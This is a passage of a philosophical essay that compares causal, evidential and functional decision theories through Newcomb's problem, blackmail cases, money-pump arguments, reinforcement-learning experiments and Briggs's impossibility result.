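Vanessa Kosoy's 2025 formal comparison of these theories shows where CDT and FDT diverge. Each theory assigns a probability distribution over outcomes to every policy and recommends the policy with the lowest expected loss. CDT also requires that two policies give the same probability to any course of events compatible with both. Counterfactual mugging violates this requirement. "The coin lands tails and the agent gets $10,000" is compatible with both a policy of paying on heads and a policy of refusing, since nobody asks her to pay on tails, but only the first policy makes it likely. Newcomb's problem meets the requirement trivially, because no course of events is compatible with both taking one box and taking two. The theories differ in that problem because they assign different distributions to the same policies.

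Kosoy thinks it is unclear how to define FDT's distributions rigorously, and proposes a rule that doesn't need them. The rule comes from infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent's belief is a set of probability distributions and she prepares for the worst of them. To evaluate a policy, she adds up the losses under each distribution, counting only outcomes where her behaviour fits that policy. The policy's score is the highest of these totals, and she picks the policy with the lowest score.

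In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, her belief could contain two distributions. In one she takes one box and it is full, and in the other she takes both and the opaque box is empty. Count any shortfall from $1,001,000 as a loss:

| | Losses if "one box, full" | Losses if "both boxes, empty" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of taking one box | $1,000 | $0 (behaviour doesn't fit) | $1,000 |
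| Policy of taking both | $0 (behaviour doesn't fit) | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

She takes one box without ever asking what would happen if her algorithm returned something different. She only has to believe that one of the two distributions is correct.

Kosoy's main theorem is that, for a broad class of problems, this rule and FDT recommend the same policy if the problem repeats often enough. The class includes every problem in which nothing depends on what the agent would do in situations that have no chance of arising. Parfit's hitchhiker with an infallible driver doesn't meet this condition, because someone who would refuse to pay never reaches the city, yet what she would do there determines whether he rescues her. If the driver is 99% accurate, she sometimes reaches the city, so the theorem applies. Kosoy considers the condition natural, because an agent who observes something she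 thought impossible should conclude that she has misunderstood the problem.

Adding the same constant to every loss can change the rule's advice, an odd feature that Kosoy acknowledges. The rule also evaluates policies by their worst case, which many decision theorists would reject. The theorem shows that an agent can reach FDT's policies without FDT's counterfactuals, but it takes those policies as the standard and doesn't show that they are rational. A related conference paper by Alexander Appel and Kosoy (2025), which *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites, gives regret bounds for robust online decision making. A regret bound limits how much a learner can lose compared with the best policy available. Such results concern whether an agent could learn to act well under beliefs of this kind. They don't settle whether she should pay after the coin has landed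 heads.

### Paying when the outcome is certain

The most common objection to FDT is that it recommends acts the agent knows to be worse. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, at a cost to the agent of $1,000,000, unless she pays $1,000. He runs the program only if he predicts that she will pay. Suppose he wrongly predicts payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse. Refusing then has an expected loss of $900, less than the $1,000 lost by someone who pays. FDT therefore recommends that she refuse even when she knows the program is running, although she will then lose $1,000,000 instead of $1,000.

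MacAskill objects that this violates a basic constraint he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain of the outcome of each option should choose the best one. Schwarz considers a victim who has been threatened with ruin and could escape it by paying $1. He calls the advice to refuse "insane", since she has already received the threat and can no longer avoid it. He admits, however, that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

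The LessWrong user dxu replied to Schwarz that the person reading the threat may only be a hypothetical version of the agent that the blackmailer is considering, in which case her decision settles whether he threatens the real one. If she takes this possibility seriously, CDT can also recommend refusing, just as it can recommend one-boxing to someone who thinks she may be a simulation. But Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and dxu gives a victim who is equally sure no reason to lose a million dollars.

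Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on the results of having a policy of refusing. People who refuse lose less on average, and FDT lets them do so without a binding commitment in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares also fault EDT because its followers would sometimes pay to avoid information, for example by buying a blindfold in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. A causal theorist can agree that these are good reasons to want the policy before the blackmailer makes his prediction. The dispute is about whether they are still reasons for someone who already has the letter.

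*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that such reasons don't belong to decision theory. On this view, an agent who pays the driver is cooperating with her past self, who would have wanted her to pay. The essay claims that this interpretation gives exactly the same recommendations and seems much less strange. Schwarz also thinks we can get most of the benefits without changing the theory. A causal agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than give in, so blackmailers will leave her alone. CDT recommends that twins stay silent if they care about each other's prison sentences as much as their own. This strategy works for agents whose values we can choose, but it doesn't settle what an agent who cares only about money should do.

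Schwarz's Procreation case is meant to show that FDT can also be bad for its followers. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. FDT therefore tells him to have children, and he is miserable, while a man who follows CDT stays childless and happy. A commenter objected that if father and son could not have chosen differently, the same must be true of every earlier generation, which leads to an infinite regress. Schwarz replied that he had meant only that they probably choose alike, and that he could see no statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better in this case. Unlike in the blackmail case, the agent can't say that his policy has protected him, because he exists as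 a result of his father's choice.

### How much is new?

The idea of evaluating dispositions or plans instead of single acts is older than LessWrong. Yudkowsky and Soares cite similar ideas in work by David Gauthier, Gary Drescher, Christopher Meacham and Wolfgang Spohn. Schwarz adds Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory" and thinks FDT closely resembles both Fisher's theory and Gauthier's in *Morals by Agreement*. FDT's most distinctive claim is that an agent should set the output of a computation, wherever that computation occurs.

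Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as another way to fill in Joyce's common formula, with a new kind of supposition in place of the evidential or causal one. This is plausible for the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, if we set aside the problem of supposing something impossible. If the agent supposes that her procedure returns "cooperate", she is certain to cooperate, as Joyce's axioms require. A causal theorist could keep Lewis's formula and let the dependency hypotheses describe what depends on her procedure's output. Schwarz notes that if FDT were just a view about what would happen if the agent chose an act, it would be a special case of CDT as Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper understood it.

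But the blackmail case violates Joyce's requirement. If the agent supposes that her procedure returns "refuse" on receiving a threat, she should conclude that she will probably never receive one, and so will probably never refuse. One can meet the requirement by treating policies as the options, because supposing that she has a policy of refusing makes it certain that she has that policy. But the theory then no longer evaluates the choice she faces now, given what she now knows, which is what both EDT and CDT were designed to evaluate.

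These theories are therefore rivals to both EDT and CDT because they recommend paying the driver and paying the $100. Neither EDT nor CDT recommends this to an agent who has updated on her situation. To reach either verdict, she must choose by her prior beliefs. Subjunctive dependence is one way to connect her policy with the driver's judgement or the coin-tosser's prediction, but an evidential theorist who gives up updating can make the same connection with ordinary conditional probabilities.

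## What would count as evidence for a new theory?

Defenders of functional or updateless decision theory need to show that it gives better advice than EDT and CDT, not just different advice, using evidence that someone who doesn't already accept the theory could recognise. Philosophers have appealed to judgements about cases, winnings, betting losses, learning experiments and impossibility proofs. Some of these appeals assume part of the conclusion they are meant to support.

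### Judgements about cases

Most objections to EDT and CDT begin with a judgement that some act would be irrational. Newcomb's problem is a poor source of such judgements because people persistently disagree about it. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39% of 1,071 philosophers accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31% accepted or leaned towards one, and 31% gave another answer. Another 714 skipped the question or said they didn't know enough about it. Two-boxers made up about 60% of those who picked a side in 2009 and about 56% in 2020.

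Specialists are less divided. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post that breaks the answers down by field, 73% of 48 decision theorists chose two boxes and 21% chose one. The post calls them "astonishingly wrong". *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* describes polls collected by Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, in which most groups outside philosophy were more evenly split but leaned towards one box.

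Studying the arguments may lead people to the right answer, but it may also be that people who already find CDT natural are more likely to become decision theorists, or that students pick up the answer from their teachers. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to question the same people before and after they studied the subject. If specialists take two boxes because they accept CDT, their judgement isn't independent evidence for it. Dohrn's informal poll about the psychopath button partly avoided this problem by leaving out decision theorists.

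Philosophers' lasting disagreement over Newcomb's problem weakens any argument that starts by calling one answer obvious, but it doesn't support a rival to EDT and CDT. A rival gains support from people whose judgements across several cases fit neither theory. The PhilPapers question about Newcomb's problem can't identify them because it covers only one case.

### Winnings

One-boxers like to ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. Suppose 1,000 people of each kind face the 90%-accurate predictor:

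| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 900 people get $1,000,000 | 100 people get $0 | $900,000 |
| Two-boxers | 100 people get $1,001,000 | 900 people get $1,000 | $101,000 |

Anyone could have predicted that the one-boxers would do better on average. The dialogue *Newcomb University* touches on this objection and quotes Arif Ahmed's claim that one-boxing will enrich us as surely as fire will burn.

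Schwarz accepts that almost all one-boxers leave with a million, but still calls their choice irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists generally reply that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. Two-boxers are poorer because most of them faced an empty box. Whether the box was full or empty, two-boxers left with $1,000 more than one-boxers who faced the same contents.

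This is Simpson's paradox again, and a causal theorist chooses between the comparisons as the doctor did, by asking whether the act affects which group someone is in. Taking one box doesn't affect whether the opaque box is full, so she compares people within each column. A one-boxer agrees that the choice has no such effect, but denies that this makes the overall averages irrelevant. The argument from winnings and the causal reply therefore each assume the side of the original dispute they are meant to support.

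Average winnings also can't rank theories in general. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) note in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that any theory will earn less than a rival in a problem that rewards agents simply for using the rival.

Frank Arntzenius turned the argument against EDT in 2008 with a case about baseball. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. Mary must bet on one team before each game, and a perfect predictor tells her before she bets whether she will win.

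| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

If Mary hears that she will win, the Red Sox bet is worth $2 under EDT and the Yankees bet is worth $1. If she hears that she will lose, they are worth −$1 and −$2. She therefore always backs the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game, while someone who always backs the Yankees gains the same amount.

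CDT recommends betting on the Yankees if Mary starts out equally likely to make either bet, because she remains 90% confident that they will win whichever message she hears. This reasoning doesn't hold if she already knows that she will bet on the Yankees, since she could then infer from "you will lose" that the Red Sox will win.

An evidential theorist can answer much as the causal theorist did in Newcomb's problem. Among people who hear that they will win, those who back the Red Sox do $1 better, and the same is true among people who hear that they will lose. Red Sox backers are poorer overall because they hear more often that they will lose. The evidential theorist compares people who have the same information, while the causal theorist compares people in the same circumstances outside their control. Ian Wells, in a 2019 paper on equal opportunity and Newcomb's problem, accepts the causal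 reply to the original argument and constructs another case to turn the argument against EDT. But the two sides also disagree about what makes opportunities equal.

If we always judge choices by their average winnings overall, we should take one box and bet on the Yankees. Updateless theory recommends both, because it evaluates each policy by its expected results before the agent learns anything. The argument from winnings thus supports a new theory better than it supports EDT. But someone who thinks an agent should use what she has since learned has no reason to judge choices by their overall averages.

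### Voluntary losses

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a case in which a causal agent gives up money she could have kept, which a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem never does. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't buy. She and the buyer both think her prediction is 75% likely to be right.

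Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's credences that the seller predicted a purchase of box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his credence that she predicted no purchase. Box 1 contains money unless she predicted that he would buy it, and the same goes for box 2:

P(money in box 1) + P(money in box 2) = (p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀

The probabilities that the boxes contain money sum to at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of one half or more. Under CDT, that box's contents are worth at least $1.50, which is at least 50 cents more than its $1 price. But whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing money, so he loses an average of 25 cents (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). EDT recommends buying nothing.

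The causal theorist can't blame this loss on having worse options, because he could have declined to buy. Someone who doubts that she will ever face Newcomb's problem may not care how much money CDT would lose her there, but sellers would seek out causal theorists they could exploit in this way.

A loss "on average" is less clearly neutral evidence, since EDT and CDT disagree about which expectations should guide a choice. The buyer expects a profit when he chooses, although as soon as he has paid he will agree with the seller that he should expect a loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier decision that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't commit on Monday to refusing the boxes, and he knows he will follow CDT and buy one. He expects to lose 25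 cents if the sale goes ahead, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

The loss comes from Tuesday's purchase, which is a bad deal by CDT's own calculation on Monday. An evidential theorist therefore doesn't have to impose her expectations on the buyer. EDT would also recommend paying on Monday if the buyer knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday.

The seller doesn't need to be nearly so accurate. If she correctly predicts which box he will buy 55% of the time, she can put between $2 and about $2.22 in the other box and still make a profit. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a program for playing rock-paper-scissors that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds, so people can be predictable even when being predictable makes them lose. A buyer could toss a coin instead of choosing a box, but CDT never strictly prefers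 the coin, and a seller who sees him toss it could empty the boxes.

Schwarz replies in his blog post *More troublesome sequential choices* that the argument uses the wrong version of CDT. He thinks the chosen act should maximise expected utility according to the agent's credences at the time of choice. By then, buying either box would make the other look better, and buying neither would make both look good, so the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer has at least an even chance of finding money in whichever box he takes. He then makes 50 cents on average, more than someone who follows EDT would make.

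If the seller can foresee it, no choice is stable. Schwarz suggests that refusing both boxes is then intuitively better than buying one, though he would understand someone who said that rationality doesn't settle this case. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already considered the appeal to stable choices, and they describe a seller who leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will randomise. If the buyer knows he will randomise, he has a reason to buy nothing, but if he knows he will buy nothing, he has a reason to buy. Schwarz's version of CDT avoids the original loss, but it needs a further rule for cases like this.

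Another way to repair CDT still recommends two-boxing. The buyer could use several probability distributions, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is. If he judges each option by the distribution that makes it look worst, he will refuse to buy either box. He will still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both is worth $1,000 more than taking one on every distribution. This cautious version of CDT agrees with EDT about the seller's offer and with standard CDT about Newcomb's problem, so it is a rival to both. The seller's offer is therefore evidence against standard CDT, but not necessarily for one-boxing.

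### Losses over several choices

Other arguments depend on more than one choice. *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective* (Ahmed 2018) argues that CDT can lead to guaranteed losses because it ignores the evidence an act provides when the agent chooses it, even though that evidence matters to her later decisions. Ahmed traces the problem to the idea that agents have a special perspective on the acts they are considering. According to the blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, his argument relies on a principle that two-boxers accept, that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that an identifiable alternative would leave you better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts.

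Gallow gives an example with three boxes. You take one and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next, going from A to B, from B to C, or from C to A. A reliable predictor has foreseen both choices and filled the boxes according to where you would end up:

| | Predicted to end with A | Predicted to end with B | Predicted to end with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| Contents of B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
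| Contents of C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

Suppose you have taken A. The predictor almost certainly foresaw this, so she expected you to end up with A or B. If she expected A, swapping gets you $100 − $60 = $40 instead of nothing. If she expected B, swapping loses you $60, while keeping A loses you $100. CDT therefore recommends swapping, which is $40 better in either case. But people who swap usually lose $60, while people who keep their box usually break even.

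In the abstract on PhilArchive, Gallow says that such behaviour leads to poverty in the long run, but he urges caution about condemning CDT for it. He thinks causal theorists should use the case to work out when one decision counts as part of a larger one. Schwarz compares the case to Newcomb's problem. The predictor puts −$100 in the first box of someone who will swap and $0 in the first box of someone who won't, so the set-up favours agents who follow EDT.

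A causal theorist can also deny that rationality applies directly to sequences of choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common view on which a sequence is rational if each choice in it is rational, because an agent controls only the choice in front of her. In Newcomb's problem, CDT also recommends that an agent commit to taking one box before the predictor examines her but take both afterwards, and most decision theorists don't count this against it. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the examination explains why the agent's view changes, whereas nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday to explain the change in the buyer's. Besides, the seller's original offer involves only one choice, so this defence doesn't apply to it.

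In XOR blackmail, people who follow EDT lose more on average than people who ignore the blackmailer's letter, so someone who rejects CDT because of predictable losses should be uneasy about EDT too.

### What learners come to do

If repeated experience always led agents to the same choice, that might look like neutral evidence. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied programs that learn by trying acts and receiving rewards. The rewards depend on the act and also directly on the program's policy, meaning the probability that it performs each act. In one of their examples, if other drivers learn that a self-driving car is always careful, they may start cutting in front of it, even on a day when it happens to drive aggressively.

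The programs estimate the value of each act and use the estimates to choose. One common kind usually takes the act with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. A second kind, called softmax, gives acts with higher estimates a higher probability and becomes less random over time.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability r, where r is the program's own probability of taking one box. A full box pays 10, and taking both adds 5:

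One box: 10r

Both boxes: 10r + 5

Average for the policy: r × 10r + (1 − r) × (10r + 5) = 5 + 5r

The best policy is to always take one box, which averages 10. But suppose a program almost always takes one box and occasionally tries both. When it tries both, the box is still almost certainly full, because the predictor responds to the policy, not that day's act. The program gets 15, raises its estimate for taking both, and takes both more often. If it keeps exploring, the only policy it can settle on is taking both, which averages 5.

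Bell and colleagues prove that a program can settle only on a ratifiable policy if it ends up choosing only the acts with the highest estimated value and its estimates become accurate whenever its policy settles down. A policy is ratifiable if every act it includes has the highest expected reward given that policy. A program that stops exploring meets a weaker condition and may keep taking one box, because it no longer gets data on the reward for taking both.

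A ratifiable policy always exists if small changes in the policy never cause sudden jumps in the rewards or in what happens next, but programs don't always find one. In a version of Death in Damascus where both cities are equally pleasant, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy. A program that nearly always takes the act it rates highest can't settle on this policy. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem in which softmax programs almost surely never settle on any policy.

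Bell and colleagues' experiments gave mixed results. When meeting Death in Aleppo was worth 5 instead of 0, softmax programs reliably learned the best policy, which was to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, as long as their randomness decreased slowly enough. But in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copied the program's probabilities, with losses counting ten times as much as wins, the programs' most likely move kept changing. Bell and colleagues suspect that the programs never settle, but haven't proved it.

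These results don't show that learning favours CDT. If the predictor foresees each act with a fixed accuracy, and the program can't randomise in a way the predictor misses, one-boxing pays more on average and an ordinary program will learn to one-box. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports an earlier experiment in which unmodified learners likewise learned the acts with the highest expected utility in Newcomb's problem and the prisoners' dilemma. Bell and colleagues also cite work on programs that assign values to whole policies. These programs usually learn the policy with the highest evidential value.

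What a program learns depends on what the predictor responds to and on whether the program evaluates acts or policies. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed Agency*, adds that it also depends on how the program is scored. If an overseer rewards an agent according to the expected value of its acts, the overseer's decision theory describes the agent's behaviour in some situations and the agent's own theory describes it in others. A designer has to make these decisions before learning starts, so she can't treat the outcome as independent evidence of which theory is right.

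Later work takes Bell and colleagues' result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements an agent for simple Newcomb-like problems using infra-Bayesianism, the approach behind Kosoy's rule. As its title indicates, the paper measures success by worst-case performance. An agent can do better in the worst case and worse on average, so the comparison is evidence for a new theory only to people who already accept that measure.

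Still, the experiments are useful to a designer who wants a program to earn as much as possible. She chooses its learning method before any predictor responds to it, so CDT and EDT can both recommend a method that will learn to take one box. A two-boxer can accept this and still say that the program would earn 5 more on any particular day by taking both boxes.

### Limits on any theory

If EDT and CDT both face counterexamples, it is tempting to infer that some other theory avoids them all. Ray Briggs argued against this in 2010. Briggs treats an agent's possible future selves, one for each act, as voters who rank the acts by what they would believe after choosing. Two conditions then seem reasonable:

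1. If every self prefers one act to another, the theory should rank it higher.
2. The ranking of two acts should depend only on the preferences of the selves who would perform one of them.

No theory that ranks all the acts can always meet both. We can see why in Gallow's three-box case if we remove the option to swap and make the predictor almost perfect. The self who takes A thinks that A holds $0, B holds $100 and C holds −$100, so she prefers B to A and A to C. The self who takes B prefers C to B and B to A, and the self who takes C prefers A to C and C to B.

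By the second condition, only the preferences of the selves who take A or B matter when we compare A and B, and both prefer B. If the third self also preferred B, the first condition would rank B above A. Since her preference makes no difference, B must rank above A whatever she prefers. The same reasoning ranks C above B and A above C, but no ranking can include all three.

EDT violates the first condition in Newcomb's problem, where the one-boxing self and the two-boxing self both think that taking both boxes would pay $1,000 more. CDT violates the second condition in the case of Gallow's boxes. If the agent thinks the three predictions are equally likely, each box is worth $0 to her under CDT, because the comparison of A with B includes the opinion of the self who takes C, which cancels the opinions of the other two.

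Any new theory that ranks every act will also have to violate one of the conditions in some case. Its defenders therefore can't just list EDT's and CDT's failures; they must show that their own theory's are less serious. The proof requires no assumption about which box to take, but how persuasive it is depends on how attractive one finds the conditions, and a committed one-boxer has already rejected the first.

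Gerard Rothfus reaches a similar conclusion about losses over time. In *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024), he considers the charge that EDT and CDT are dynamically inconsistent (roughly, that an agent may fail to carry out a plan that the theory recommended). He argues that, under the assumptions about belief that support this charge, it applies to every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates. Many rivals to CDT may therefore share, in other cases, the problem of the buyer who pays on Monday to avoid his own choice on Tuesday.

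### A test for reductions

People who think no new theory is needed also have to support their view. Anyone who claims that careful modelling removes the conflict must have a way of choosing the model before knowing which act it will favour. Otherwise, as Vassend warned, they can adjust the probabilities to get the answer they want. Their proposal therefore needs one rule that assigns a model to each problem without mentioning the right answer, and another that derives advice from the model.

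Such a proposal can fail. If two problems have the same model but different correct answers, at least one of the rules is wrong. Three pairs from earlier sections show how this works:

| Pair of problems | What they have in common | Who thinks the answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| The 850 patients, grouped by earlier illness or by blood pressure after treatment | Recorded frequencies | Both sides |
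| A box filled after a brain scan or after a camera sees the choice | Probability of each report given the choice | Two-boxers |
| The smoking gene and Newcomb's problem | Common-cause graph | People who would smoke and take one box |

Only the patient example is a refutation that both evidential and causal theorists can accept. Both can agree that the doctor should give different treatments in the two stories, so recorded frequencies alone can't determine the rational choice. The brain scan and camera cases count against Wolpert and Benford's analysis for someone who takes both boxes after the scan, but not for a one-boxer, who gives the same answer in both cases. The third pair of cases is likewise convincing only to people who share both judgements.

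Someone whose reduction fails can separate the two problems by adding a detail to the model. This is reasonable if she can explain why the detail matters and uses it in other problems too. If she adds a new detail whenever an answer comes out wrong, her theory no longer predicts anything.

*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, a forum post that defends evidential reasoning, suggests details that one could check in advance. An agent who reads a study linking an act to some condition should ask how accurately the study described its subjects and how well they represent people who know about the study. In one case, people have already drunk one of two sodas. One soda is associated with winning a million dollars and with choosing chocolate ice cream, while choosing vanilla pays $1,000. The post recommends chocolate unless the earlier subjects, unlike the agent, didn't know about the connection. This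 rule meets the first requirement, because one can find out what the subjects knew without deciding which ice cream to choose. But a causal theorist would choose vanilla either way, so the rule helps an evidential theorist set her probabilities but doesn't remove the conflict.

We could test Huttegger's claim about self-knowledge more directly by having people write down their inclinations and reasons before they choose, then checking how accurate the predictor is among people who wrote the same thing. If the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time about each choice, EDT will still recommend that they take one box. Huttegger could reply that they didn't know themselves well enough, but he would then need a way to measure self-knowledge that doesn't depend on whether the predictor succeeded.
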